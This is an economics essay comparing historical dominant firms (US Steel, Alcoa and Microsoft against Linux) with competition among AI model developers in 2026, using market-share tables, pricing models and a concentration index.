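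Gans concludes that market power depends heavily on whether firms can buy and sell data. If they can, a newcomer can buy the data it lacks; otherwise, a company that already holds the data keeps its advantage. A developer with more users does not automatically pull ahead by learning from them. Korinek and Vipra cite Gans's result that this kind of learning can favour the firm that is behind, provided that each additional piece of data adds much less than the last, because that firm then gains more from its next million users than the leader does.

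### Several leaders or one

The strongest argument for a single winner is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the company with the best model may build the next one faster and widen its lead each time. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic puts this loop at the centre of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

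The loop produces a runaway leader only if the models improve at least as fast as progress gets harder. It also works for every developer with a strong model, including those close behind the leader. A runner-up that is only slightly slower can stay close enough to take the lead when the leader makes a mistake or a new method comes along.

Fixed costs and quality competition therefore favour a leading group of perhaps two to five developers, with many cheaper suppliers below them. The theory gives a lower bound on concentration, which is why Sutton (2007), in *Market Structure*, calls the research that followed his earlier book the "bounds approach". The four survivors in the example are identical, and the theory does not predict that one of them will pull ahead, or which companies will survive.

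## Steel and aluminium: what ended two dominant firms

The United States Steel Corporation and the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) are two well-documented cases of a dominant firm losing its position. U.S. Steel started in 1901 with about two-thirds of the American steel market, and its share had halved by the 1930s as competitors grew faster. Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium for about fifty years. It then gained two large competitors within a few years, because the federal government wanted more aluminium for the Second World War and more competition in the industry afterwards.

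### How US Steel lost a third of the market

The merger that created US Steel headed off a price war. In 1900 Carnegie Steel was the cheapest American producer, but J. P. Morgan and other financiers controlled many of the mills that turned raw steel into finished goods, and those mills were buying less from it. Reback describes how Andrew Carnegie planned his own finishing mills and told his partners he was willing to cut prices. Early in 1901 Morgan agreed to buy him out, and Carnegie took $300 million in US Steel bonds. The new company had 60% of the country's primary steel capacity, and the tube and tinplate companies it absorbed each had about 90% of their markets.

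US Steel's share of the American market fell from two-thirds in 1901 to one-third by the 1930s, according to McCraw and Reinhardt's *Losing to Win* (1989). *United States Steel*, a company history, gives 67% for 1901 and about 50% for 1911. Another company history, *United States Steel Corporation*, reports that the share stayed near 33% until the 1950s.

US Steel kept growing throughout the early decline in its market share. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920) quotes a lower-court judge who used a different measure, the company's share of domestic business, and found that it fell from 50.1% to 40.9% in the first ten years. Over the same period, the company's business grew by 40.6%, while that of eight competitors grew by between 63% and 3,779%. If both sets of figures count the same sales, the rest of the industry roughly doubled.

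US Steel's chairman, Elbert Gary, cared a great deal about steady prices. From 1907 he invited the heads of rival companies to what became known as the Gary dinners, where committees of competing producers worked to keep prices up. Earlier steelmakers had formed pools, agreements to fix prices or share out sales, and the lower court called the dinners "pools without penalties". The companies stopped holding the dinners nine months before the government sued US Steel in 1911.

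Under the arrangement, US Steel kept to its published prices while competitors often sold below theirs, so the competitors took a growing share of the orders. In 1911 Gary told federal investigators that the heads of his own subsidiaries had criticised him sharply for the arrangement.

### A dominant firm or a leading group

The dinners make it hard to say what kind of market this was. *Pricing Behavior: The Pricing Hypotheses Examined* (2023), an online copy of an older study of steel pricing, contrasts two views. Stigler thought US Steel was a dominant firm, while Parsons and Ray (1975), in *The United States Steel Consolidation*, described the industry as a "dominant cartel", a leading group that coordinates its prices. *Theory of pricing in steel US industry* (2023), on the same website, lists a third possibility, barometric price leadership, in which one firm announces price changes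 and the others follow only because the changes track what competition would have produced anyway.

The lower court's evidence favours the cartel explanation. Two of its judges found no proof that US Steel had ever been able to control steel prices by itself. When competitors refused to act together, competition set the company's prices. The formula for the Lerner index in the dominant firm model shows why Gary needed competitors' help. If market demand has an elasticity of 1 and fringe supply an elasticity of 2, a firm with 41% of sales acting alone has an index of 0.19, while a group with 90% of sales acting as one firm has an index of 0.75.

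Barometric leadership is difficult to rule out, because copying a rival's price looks the same whether that price is high or competitive. The same difficulty would arise in today's AI market if every developer matched one company's price cut.

### Iron ore

Parsons and Ray attribute much of US Steel's power to its control of iron ore. Newspapers in 1901 expected the merged company to control more than 75% of the country's ore, and in 1906 it added a long lease on land belonging to the Great Northern Railway. Competitors that could not get ore could not expand, however high the price of steel rose.

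But the competitors did expand. McCraw and Reinhardt think Parsons and Ray overstated the importance of ore, partly because US Steel later gave up a large part of its holdings. US Steel even made deals that gave Bethlehem Steel access to Minnesota ore. Charles Schwab, US Steel's first president, took over Bethlehem after resigning in 1903 and built it into the country's second-largest steelmaker.

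*United States Steel's Acquisition of the Great Northern Ore Properties* (1996) also disputes that the 1906 lease was meant to keep ore from rivals. It uses share prices, much as Reback did for the merger, and concludes that the lease made mining more efficient and lowered steel prices. The lease probably encouraged investment in the mines, since a company is more willing to spend money on a mine if it knows it will get the ore.

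### Was losing share a mistake?

One explanation for the decline is dynamic limit pricing, in which a firm may do best to charge high prices early and let its rivals grow. Hideki Yamawaki (1985) studied American steel this way, as a case of dominant-firm pricing and fringe expansion. McCraw and Reinhardt agree that the decline is consistent with such theories but think the surviving data are too limited for much formal testing.

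They also doubt that Gary was simply maximising profit. They conclude from the company's early history that he wanted stable prices for their own sake, that he feared an antitrust suit, and that the company's organisation was weak. Gary's 1911 interview supports the claim that he feared a suit. He said that US Steel had started with too large a share of the business in tubes, wire and tinplate, and that his policy was to let those shares fall. He had reason to tell government investigators this in the year the government sued, so his account of his motives should be treated with some caution. The complaints from his subsidiaries are more convincing, because they show that people inside the company knew what the policy was costing.

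The policy may have saved the company from being broken up. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil and American Tobacco in 1911 but left US Steel intact in 1920, and its opinion in that case emphasized the company's shrinking share and its rivals' growth. McCraw and Reinhardt's title, *Losing to Win*, refers to giving up market share to avoid a break-up.

Critics also have good reason to blame poor management, since McCraw and Reinhardt count the company's organisation among its problems. But if management were the main explanation, many well-run companies would have avoided losing share, and few did. McCraw and Reinhardt cite a 1984 study by Richard Caves, Michael Fortunato and Pankaj Ghemawat of 34 large companies of that period. The companies' average market share fell from 69% in 1905 to 45% in 1929. At that rate a share halves in about 39 years, close to Schmalensee's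 estimate of 37 years for US Steel. The companies with the strongest barriers to entry kept higher profits, lost share more slowly, or both, and most of the barriers around steel were lower than average.

The firms formed by later steel mergers also lost market share. British Steel had about 70% of its home market when it formed in 1967 and 48% in 1980. Nippon Steel's share of Japanese raw steel fell from 36% in 1967 to 28% in 1984. Part of this pattern comes from selection, because researchers who pick companies at their largest will usually find that they shrink. Even so, a leader that grows by buying competitors, without becoming much better than those that remain, seems to lose share whoever is in charge.

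### The 1920 ruling

The justices voted four to three against breaking up US Steel. Justice McKenna's majority opinion held that the company was more powerful than any one competitor but no more powerful than all of them together, so it had never achieved a monopoly. The law, he wrote, "does not make mere size an offence". The dissenters thought the merger had been illegal from the start. They also pointed out that US Steel usually kept about $75 million in cash, more than any competitor's total capitalisation, and could dominate the trade again at any time.

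McKenna thought the government contradicted itself by saying both that US Steel oppressed its competitors and that they grew rich by copying its prices. Economists would now expect rivals to prosper this way under a price umbrella, so their contentment is poor evidence that US Steel lacked power.

The testimony of customers is harder to dismiss. US Steel called about 200 of them as witnesses, and the government found none who would say they had to accept the company's prices. But a buyer who can choose among several sellers at similar prices may think the market is competitive without knowing how low the price would have been if no firm had been dominant.

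### Alcoa's fifty years alone

Making aluminium takes two main steps. A plant first extracts alumina, a compound of aluminium and oxygen, from an ore called bauxite. A smelter then dissolves the alumina in a molten bath and passes an electric current through it to remove the oxygen. Knox (1950), in a later ruling in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, put the electricity needed at about ten kilowatt-hours per pound of metal.

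Alcoa's monopoly began with patents. Charles Hall discovered the smelting process in 1886 and assigned his patent to the company, which had the exclusive right to use it until 1906. Another inventor, Charles Bradley, had found a way to smelt without an outside source of heat, which was so much cheaper that nobody without it could compete. Alcoa bought an exclusive licence to Bradley's patent in 1903, which protected its monopoly until the patent expired in 1909.

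Contracts also protected Alcoa. *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (Hand, 1945) recounts that at least three companies that sold Alcoa hydroelectric power promised not to supply any other aluminium maker. Alcoa also joined four successive cartels with foreign producers, who agreed to limit their sales in the United States or stay out. In 1912 the government obtained a court order against several of these agreements. Alcoa had failed to disclose some of the power contracts, and a judge later accepted its explanation that it had forgotten them.

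After 1912 Alcoa no longer had its patents or the forbidden agreements, yet nobody else in the United States made new aluminium until 1941. Alcoa's bauxite holdings explain only part of this. Knox reports that in 1940 Alcoa owned about 48% of the country's known high-grade deposits, but that foreign deposits were practically inexhaustible. A newcomer also needed cheap power, an alumina plant, a smelter and customers for the metal, all at once. A tariff made imports more expensive.

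Alcoa also kept building new plants, in Hand's words "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". Its output rose from less than 42 million pounds of metal in 1912 to 327 million in 1939. Its profits averaged only about 10% a year on the capital invested, which may have made entry less attractive. US Steel, by contrast, kept its prices up and left the growth to others.

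### Competition from its own old metal

About seventeen companies in the United States collected scrap aluminium, melted it and sold the ingots, which the trade called "secondary". The scrap included clean factory trimmings as well as old saucepans and car parts. All of the metal had originally come from Alcoa, except for what foreign companies had sold.

For most purposes, recycled metal was a good substitute for new metal. Hand reports that the price difference was usually between one and two cents a pound, and that recycled metal occasionally cost more when it contained the right alloy. But aircraft and cable makers insisted on new metal, and many other buyers were wary of scrap.

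Scrap is an unusual kind of competition because its supply depends on the leader's past sales. We can change the example from the discussion of dominant-firm pricing to show the effect. At a price of P, buyers want 100 − P units each decade, and making a new unit costs $20. Half of the metal sold comes back as scrap ten years later, and dealers sell it for whatever it will fetch. The leader values a dollar of profit ten years from now at 60 cents today.

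| Case | Long-run price | New metal sold | Scrap sold | Leader's profit each decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metal comes back | $60 | 40 | 0 | $1,600 |
| Scrap returns, and the leader ignores its effect on future sales | $47 | 27 | 27 | $711 |
| Scrap returns, and the leader plans for it | $53 | 23 | 23 | $778 |

A leader that plans ahead sells less, because half of each unit it sells today will return as competing scrap in ten years. In the first decade, before any scrap exists, it charges about $65, more than an ordinary monopolist would. Once the market settles, it makes only half of all sales but still charges more than two and a half times its cost.

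*Alcoa Revisited* (Gaskins, 1974) analyses this problem with a model in which the monopolist also starts above the ordinary monopoly price. Valerie Suslow (1986) estimated Alcoa's actual market power between the world wars, allowing for recycled metal, and found a Lerner index of 0.59, which means a price nearly two and a half times marginal cost. Such a margin is compatible with a 10% return on capital because smelters are expensive to build. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 similarly show high margins on each answer but little or no profit after the cost of developing models.

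### Ninety, sixty-four or thirty-three per cent

The government sued Alcoa in 1937 for monopolising the market in new aluminium ingot. The trial judge dismissed the case in 1942. An appeal court reversed him in 1945, mainly because Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, measured a different market than the trial judge had.

To illustrate the difference in round numbers, suppose Alcoa makes 90 units of metal, importers bring in 10, and dealers sell 40 units of scrap. Alcoa turns 65 of its 90 units into finished and semi-finished products in its own factories and sells the other 25 as ingot.

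| What counts as the market | Alcoa's share | Hand's view |
|---|---|---|
| All new metal, including what Alcoa uses itself | 90 of 100, or 90% | Enough for a monopoly |
| All new metal and scrap | 90 of 140, or 64% | Doubtful |
| Scrap and new metal, without what Alcoa uses itself | 25 of 75, or 33% | Certainly not a monopoly |

The trial judge used the last definition. Hand rejected it because a saucepan made in Alcoa's factory reduces other factories' demand for ingot, so the metal in it affects the ingot market even though Alcoa never sells it as ingot. The remaining choice, between 64% and 90%, depended on whether to count scrap.

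Hand accepted that scrap competed with new metal at any given moment and probably limited its price. But he excluded scrap from the market because Alcoa had controlled how much metal it originally made and could have allowed for the part that would come back. The leader in the example makes the same allowance when it plans ahead.

Hand never established how far Alcoa really planned in this way, which weakens his argument. The trial judge had found that metal took between five and twenty-five years to return as scrap, and a forecast that far ahead is mostly guesswork. Hand replied that a company with a reason to guess would guess as well as it could. In the example, scrap still hurts the leader even when it plans, leaving its profit at less than half what it would be if no metal came back.

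Hand still had to decide whether Alcoa had sought its monopoly or merely ended up with it, and he relied on its repeated expansion. If he had counted scrap as part of the market, he would probably not have reached that question. Knox later cited the reversal as an example of how defining the market can settle an antitrust case.

None of the three percentages measures how much Alcoa could raise its price. Scrap dealers had 29% of the market but could sell only what people had thrown away. Foreign producers had 7% but could probably have sent much more if the price had risen, and Hand thought the threat of imports had probably held Alcoa's price down. A competitor's ability to expand can therefore matter more than its market share.

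### The government builds two rivals

Alcoa could not make enough aluminium for the Second World War. The historian George David Smith notes that the government paid to double American capacity between 1941 and 1943. Reynolds Metals, until then known mainly for foil, became the country's second producer of new aluminium in May 1941. A federal loan financed its alumina plant and two smelters, which cost about $22 million.

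By the end of the war, the government owned aluminium plants that had cost $620 million. Its smelters were rated at more than 1.3 billion pounds a year, although some had no cheap power and could not have competed in peacetime. Alcoa's own smelters could make 650 million pounds in 1947.

Congress had directed in 1944 that the sale of these plants should encourage competition. The agency in charge looked for buyers who could rival Alcoa and helped them become producers at every stage, from alumina to finished products. It accepted prices and rents that did not necessarily reflect what the plants had cost, and paid for some of the engineering work. Reynolds and a newcomer, Kaiser, benefited most. By 1948 Alcoa was making 52% of the new aluminium produced in the United States, Reynolds 27% and Kaiser 21%.

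Hand had postponed the remedy until the results of these sales were known. When the case came back to Judge John Knox, he had to define the market again, and this time counted old scrap. He reasoned that Alcoa had not controlled its own output during the war, and that Reynolds and Kaiser would now also be making metal that would come back as scrap. He also measured the producers by all the aluminium they sold, much of it as sheet and other products, rather than by ingot alone.

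On that basis Alcoa had about half the market in 1948. The government emphasised a narrower market, sales of new metal to independent manufacturers, in which Alcoa still had 85%. Knox thought Reynolds and Kaiser had low shares of that market because they chose to use most of their metal themselves. He did not break up Alcoa, but he ordered the large shareholders who owned stock in both Alcoa and its Canadian sister company to give up one holding or the other.

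The government had turned a monopoly with a fringe of scrap dealers into a leading group of three with a similar fringe. In the previous 29 years, court orders and expired patents had not brought in a new American producer, and the government probably needed the war to justify the expense of building plants. Private investors would have had to pay the full cost of the same plants while competing with Alcoa's established business.

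### What decides whether a fringe can grow

The first condition is control of the scarce input. US Steel gave up ore and its competitors grew. Alcoa tied up electricity supplies early, and by the time its contracts lapsed it had a long lead in plants and experience. The leading AI developers are more like US Steel in this respect, since most of them buy or rent computing power from companies that also sell it to others. A leader that bought up the available chips for years ahead would be more like early Alcoa.

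Rivals also need to be able to expand. Scrap dealers could sell only as much metal as people discarded. Steelmakers could build new mills, but that took years. Hosts of open-weight models can expand faster than either because they only have to rent chips. If a developer trained such a model by distillation, it used the leader's earlier answers somewhat as scrap dealers used metal that Alcoa had originally made. Unlike the scrap dealers, the developer did not have to wait for anyone to discard its material.

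How far rivals' expansion can weaken a dominant firm depends on how closely their product substitutes for its own. Aircraft makers would not take scrap aluminium at any discount, and Alcoa kept a separate group of buyers for as long as that was true. Customers who need the strongest model for difficult programming may be in the same position. The market is therefore as hard to define in AI as it was in aluminium. Counting all AI use would include routine work that an open-weight model can do, so the leading developers would appear to have a smaller share than if only the hardest tasks were counted.

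In-house use raises Hand's other question, whether to count what a firm makes for itself. Sales figures leave out the answers a bank gets by running a downloaded model on its own computers, and those a developer's models produce for its own researchers. Both reduce what outsiders might otherwise buy, as Alcoa's saucepans did.

The threat of an antitrust suit helped persuade Gary to let US Steel shrink. In aluminium, public money rather than the threat of a suit produced a competitor. A government that wanted cheaper AI could copy the aluminium approach by paying for computing power and offering it to a new developer on easy terms. That would create another company capable of building dangerous models, which the government would have to bring under the same safety rules as the rest.

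## Operating systems: where free software stayed small and where it won

US Steel's rivals had to build mills before they could take its customers. A software company can copy its product for almost nothing, and some developers give their software away. The best-known example is Linux, a free operating system whose code anyone may read, change and share. An operating system runs a computer's hardware, and all the computer's other programs depend on it. Linux has been available since 1991 but still runs only about one desktop computer in twenty. It did much better on servers and supercomputers, and Google built Android, the most widely used phone system, on it.

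### The applications barrier to entry

In *United States v. Microsoft*, an antitrust case that began in 1998, the trial judge found that Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on computers with Intel-compatible chips, and would still have had over 80% if Apple's computers were included. An appeals court accepted both figures in 2001, but noted that a high share proves little if new rivals can easily take it away.

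The judges concluded that rivals could not, because of what they called the applications barrier to entry. Most people want an operating system that has many programs, and most developers want to write for one that has many users. Moving a program to another system is slow and expensive, because each program relies on routines built into its original system, such as one that draws a box on the screen. Windows had more than 70,000 programs, while IBM's rival system, OS/2, had about 2,500 at its peak. The trial judge thought this shortage had seriously held OS/2 back.

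Microsoft objected that nobody uses more than a tiny fraction of 70,000 programs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also disputed that the programs formed a real barrier. The trial judge answered that buyers do not know which programs they will want in a few years and expect new versions to keep coming out for the most popular system. OS/2 supports the judge's view, since its 2,500 programs were also far more than anyone uses.

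The barrier protects the leading system whether or not it is the best one. Microsoft did not face it when its first operating system came out, because no rival then had nearly as many users or programs as Microsoft's systems later had.

Netscape's web browser and the Java programming system offered one way around the barrier. Both ran on several operating systems and provided their own routines for developers to use. If enough developers had relied on those routines, their programs would have run on any computer, and buyers could have chosen an operating system on price and quality. The courts found that Microsoft had broken the law to stop this, partly through contract terms with computer makers that kept Netscape's share of users down.

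### Small on desktops, large elsewhere

Windows still ran about nine in ten desktop computers in June 2015, according to Fortune (2015). Ten years later, Windows had 70% of desktops and Linux 4%, according to figures from the web-traffic firm StatCounter in Procurri's *Global OS Market Share 2025* (2025). The size of the fall is uncertain because the two estimates come from different firms. Apple probably gained more from it than Linux did, since *Usage share of operating systems* puts macOS at 16% of desktops.

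Linux's measured desktop share fluctuated widely in 2026. Pomeyrol (2026), in *Linux vuelve a superar el 6% de cuota en PC según StatCounter*, reports a rise from 3.8% in May to 8.8% in August, a fall to 4.5% in September and a recovery to 6.1% in November. Nobody has explained the swings, though Harper (2026), in *Linux Desktop Market Share Surge Past 10% May Be AI Bot Driven*, passes on the suggestion that automated traffic caused the summer surge. Windows Latest (2026) notes that StatCounter also had to correct a June reading that put Windows below 60%. Linux may have gained a percentage point or two in the past year, but the swings are larger than that gain.

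On phones, Android had a 73% share and Apple's iOS had 27% in May 2025, according to Procurri. In November 2017, all 500 machines on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers ran Linux for the first time.

Linux started small on servers, the computers that run websites and company systems. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) analysed 2001 shipments to 45 countries. For a country with an income of $10,000 per person where half of all software was pirated, its equation implies about seven copies of Linux shipped for every hundred of Microsoft's server system. Shipments exclude free downloads, so the true figure was higher. In 2019 Sasha Levin, a Microsoft engineer, wrote that Linux had overtaken Windows on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud service.

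### What differed

Server and supercomputer operators are technical buyers who can install Linux themselves and fix faults that an office worker couldn't. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat cite a 1999 paper by Kuan, who expected open software to do well where the customers willing to pay the most are programmers, as with engineering tools, and closed software to do well in word processors and spreadsheets.

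These buyers also had little use for the 70,000 Windows programs. A research centre writes much of its own software and can adapt the rest, and a web server needs only a few programs, most of which already ran on Linux.

Phones differ because their users are not technical and care a great deal about apps. Android arrived before any rival had an unbeatable stock of them. Once it had the users, the barrier protected it and hurt Microsoft, whose Windows Phone never attracted enough apps and was eventually discontinued. Android's success did little for Linux on the desktop, since Android apps do not normally run there.

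Large companies also funded the free software because they sold something alongside it. IBM promised to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001 and made money from the computers and services that went with it. Google lets phone makers use Android for free and makes money from search advertising and its app store. The store is proprietary, and phone makers that want it have to accept Google's terms. A free product can therefore win most of a market and still leave one firm with a great deal of control.

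### A priced product against a free one

Many Linux enthusiasts expected it to beat Windows in the end, because thousands of users could find and fix faults faster than one company. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat built a model to test this. New buyers arrive all the time, and each of them either pays for Windows or takes Linux free. Every choice makes that system better for later buyers, because users report faults and developers write more programs for it. The influence of past choices fades with time. The balance between the two systems is

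y = (past Windows choices) − s × (past Linux choices)

where s is greater than 1 if Linux improves more with each user than Windows does. As y rises, so does the gap in value between the two systems, b, which is the most that any buyer would pay for Windows when Linux is free. Other buyers would pay amounts spread evenly between zero and b, so at a price of P the share who buy Windows is 1 − P/b.

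Each copy of Windows sold earns Microsoft money now and raises y, which lets it charge more later. Suppose the gap is $40 × y, past choices fade at a rate of a fifth a year, s is 2, and Microsoft discounts future profit at 10% a year. In the long run, the gap is $92 and Microsoft's best price is about $17. About 82% of new buyers choose Windows, and Microsoft makes an average of $13.60 per new buyer, including those who choose Linux.

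If Microsoft then switched to $46, the price with the highest immediate profit, its profit would rise to $23 per new buyer. But half of the new buyers would choose Linux, the gap would close in a little over three years, and after that nobody would pay for Windows. For each person who enters the market in a year, this policy is worth about $30 in total, compared with $136 for the patient one.

| How many times more Linux improves with each user (s) | Long-run price of Windows | New buyers who choose Linux | Microsoft's profit per new buyer |
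|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | 25% | $18.80 |
| 2 | $17 | 18% | $13.60 |
| 10 | $4 | 5% | $4.20 |

In Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model of Windows and Linux, Linux ends up with fewer users when it learns faster from them. Microsoft can plan years ahead in a way that a crowd of volunteers cannot, so it responds to faster learning by cutting its price to keep more of its buyers. They proved that if Windows starts ahead and can keep a lead at a price of zero, Linux cannot drive it out, however fast it learns.

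Microsoft told the court that it had never charged the price that would maximise its short-term profit from Windows. The model predicts that a firm protecting a lead will price this way, and the judges held that a firm that does so can still have monopoly power.

### When the free product wins

The priced product loses if past choices fade too quickly. Even if every buyer chose Windows, y could never rise above 1/d, where d is the rate of fading. Suppose Linux is so good that Windows needs a y of 2 to match it. If choices fade at a fifth a year, y can reach 5 and Windows survives. If they faded five times as fast, y could not exceed 1, and Microsoft would have to leave the market even if it gave Windows away.

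Committed users can have the same effect. In the example, Windows loses its lead if more than a third of new buyers choose Linux regardless of the price of Windows. If s is 10, the threshold is only 9%. A government that requires its offices to use Linux could therefore shift the market by far more than its own purchases.

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat looked for this effect in 22 countries and found that Linux sold better, relative to Windows, in the ten where public bodies promoted open software. All ten are in western Europe, so something else those countries share may explain the difference.

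High yearly development costs also make the firm that charges for its software more likely to leave the market, since it has to keep earning enough to cover them. Buyers who look ahead can help either side, because they will pay more for Windows if they expect it to stay ahead and less if they expect Linux to overtake it.

### How far the parallel with AI holds

No language model has 70,000 programs tied to it. Software that uses a model sends it text and gets text back, so a company can often try a rival by changing a few settings and repeating its tests. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that spending on OpenAI's models through the marketplace OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September 2026. The corporate-card company Ramp also recorded OpenAI's Astra model overtaking Anthropic's Fable that month.

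But Anthropic had led on OpenRouter since February 2024, even though OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than almost anyone. Ramp's count of businesses that pay for each company's products also changed less than its spending data. In August, 43.8% of American businesses on Ramp's platform paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI, and Anthropic was gaining slightly faster. One explanation is that companies keep accounts with several developers and move their work between them, which would fit Demirer and colleagues' finding that a growing number of firms use several models.

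AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a company's files or email, could make switching suppliers harder. Developers now sell platforms that control which agents run, what each can access and what happens when one fails. A company that builds on such a platform writes its permissions, connections and procedures to fit it, much as programmers once wrote software for Windows. The platform may also store months of context about the company's work, which a new supplier would have to rebuild.

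There is little evidence of actual lock-in so far. Marshall describes an August 2026 survey of 169 firms in which 52 of the 75 using OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's. This shows that some platforms become central to a business, but not that they are hard to leave. In the same survey, 121 firms named platforms they were considering adopting, adding or replacing within a year. The most popular platform changed between most of the monthly surveys, but so did the sample, and the firms had volunteered to take part.

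A neutral layer that works with every developer's models could make it easier to switch between them, as Netscape might have done for operating systems. A third of the firms expected to control their agents through a mix of a developer's own service and outside tools by the end of 2026, and 26% expected to rely on a developer's service alone. If a leading developer began to block outside tools or make them work badly, the comparison with Windows would be more convincing. AI could also make switching easier directly, since a model that writes code can do much of the work of moving a company's software to another platform.

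In Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model, users' past choices protect Windows by making it better for years. This protection is probably weaker in AI, where a new generation of models can make much of the earlier feedback obsolete within months. A closed AI developer stays ahead mainly by spending on the next generation. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat leave out such spending, since Microsoft can change only its price in their model.

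Linux's advantage in learning from users may also be reversed in AI. Linux users send back corrections to the code, but the developer of an open-weight model usually learns nothing when people run it on their own machines. A closed developer can study how customers use its service, as far as its privacy terms allow. Distillation gives open-weight developers some of this knowledge indirectly, because the leader's answers reflect what it has learned from its customers.

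Volunteers could build Linux because the work divides into small pieces, so one programmer can fix a fault in an evening and share the result. People improve open-weight models in this way by adapting them to a language or a trade. But a new frontier model needs one very expensive training run, and thousands of scattered home computers cannot easily share that work. The supply of strong free models therefore depends on a few companies with a reason to pay for them, such as selling cloud services. If those companies stopped paying, the models already released would fall further behind with each new closed model.

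## Who earns the money and who supplies the tokens in 2026

AI companies measure text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and charge per million tokens. In 2026 open-weight models processed a fast-growing share of the tokens that businesses bought, while Anthropic and OpenAI collected most of the money. No public source covers the whole market. Each figure comes from a company that sees only its own customers or survey respondents, and some of those companies have a financial interest in the results.

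### Where businesses spend

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on AI in business, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of companies' spending on models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier, their shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so it gains if people see Anthropic as the leader. The estimates draw on a September survey of about 400 American decision-makers. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), the respondents control just over $4 billion of AI spending, about 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo thinks businesses spend each year.

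Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports a still higher share for Anthropic, 65% of July spending on Vercel's gateway, which passes requests from customers' apps to the models they choose. Vercel calculates spending at list prices, ignoring discounts. Coding is the gateway's largest use, and Anthropic received more than 80% of spending on coding agents.

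OpenAI is almost level with Anthropic when measured by customers instead of dollars. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8% of businesses using Ramp's corporate cards paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI had 6.3%, up 2.2 points in a month. A customer count gives small and huge firms equal weight, but on Ramp, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic.

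Anthropic's revenue is similarly lopsided. Its amended prospectus, as described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), shows revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second and $1.38 billion a year earlier. The research firm Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers provided 74% of the past year's revenue, and that the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers this large can test rival models, split their work between providers and negotiate, unlike the many small buyers in the textbook dominant-firm model, who take the price as given.

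### Consumers and agents

The order is probably different among the general public. Businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, while OpenAI's ChatGPT already had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Those users did not put OpenAI far ahead in revenue. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the two companies' combined sales at about $100 billion a year in July. Anthropic's annualized sales were $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third, so it probably had about half of the total or somewhat more.

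The order changes again for AI agents. In the August survey that Marshall describes, 33% of 162 firms said their main platform for running agents was OpenAI's, 24% said Google's and 11% said Anthropic's. On Vercel's gateway in July, Google's models generated the most images, and ByteDance's led in video.

### Who supplies the tokens

Open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August, their first monthly majority, but received only 14% of the spending (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating this one gateway as the whole market.

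Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, seven of them Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but the rankings come from OpenRouter.

Menlo Ventures estimates that open models account for 19% of businesses' usage and 4% of their spending. A year earlier, the shares were 11% and 6%, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Price explains the gap between usage and spending. Open-model tokens cost an average of $0.13 per million and closed-model tokens $0.70, so a 19% share of tokens comes to about 4% of spending.

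American companies spend 89% of their open-model money on Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi gets 61% of the total, DeepSeek 15%, Z.ai's GLM 11% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%, while Meta's Llama gets 7%. Much of the money spent on Chinese models may go to American companies that host them rather than to China.

The 19% is probably too low. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all current measurements of open-model use very imprecise. The host Fireworks announced in the autumn that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customised models alone, and Lambert expects its total to be well above 100 trillion. At 100 trillion a day, Fireworks alone would process about 3 quadrillion tokens a month, roughly what Menlo Ventures estimates for all open models. But even if the survey missed half of all open-model tokens, the open share of spending would still be only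 about 8%.

| Source and period | What it counts | Sample and publisher's interest | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September | Spending through programming interfaces | About 400 American decision-makers; investor in Anthropic | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9%, open models 4% |
| Vercel, July | Spending at list prices | Apps on its gateway; sells access to many developers' models | Anthropic 65%, open models 9% |
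| Vercel, July | Tokens | Same | Anthropic 30%, DeepSeek 25%, OpenAI 13%, Google 11%; all open models 36% |
| Kharazian, October | Businesses paying each company | American users of Ramp's cards; Ramp sells expense management | Anthropic 45%, OpenAI 41%, SpaceXAI 6% |
| Marshall, August | Main platform for agents | 162 firms that volunteered; VentureBeat sells news and research | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% |

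### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

For Menlo Ventures' shares of business spending, the sum is

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

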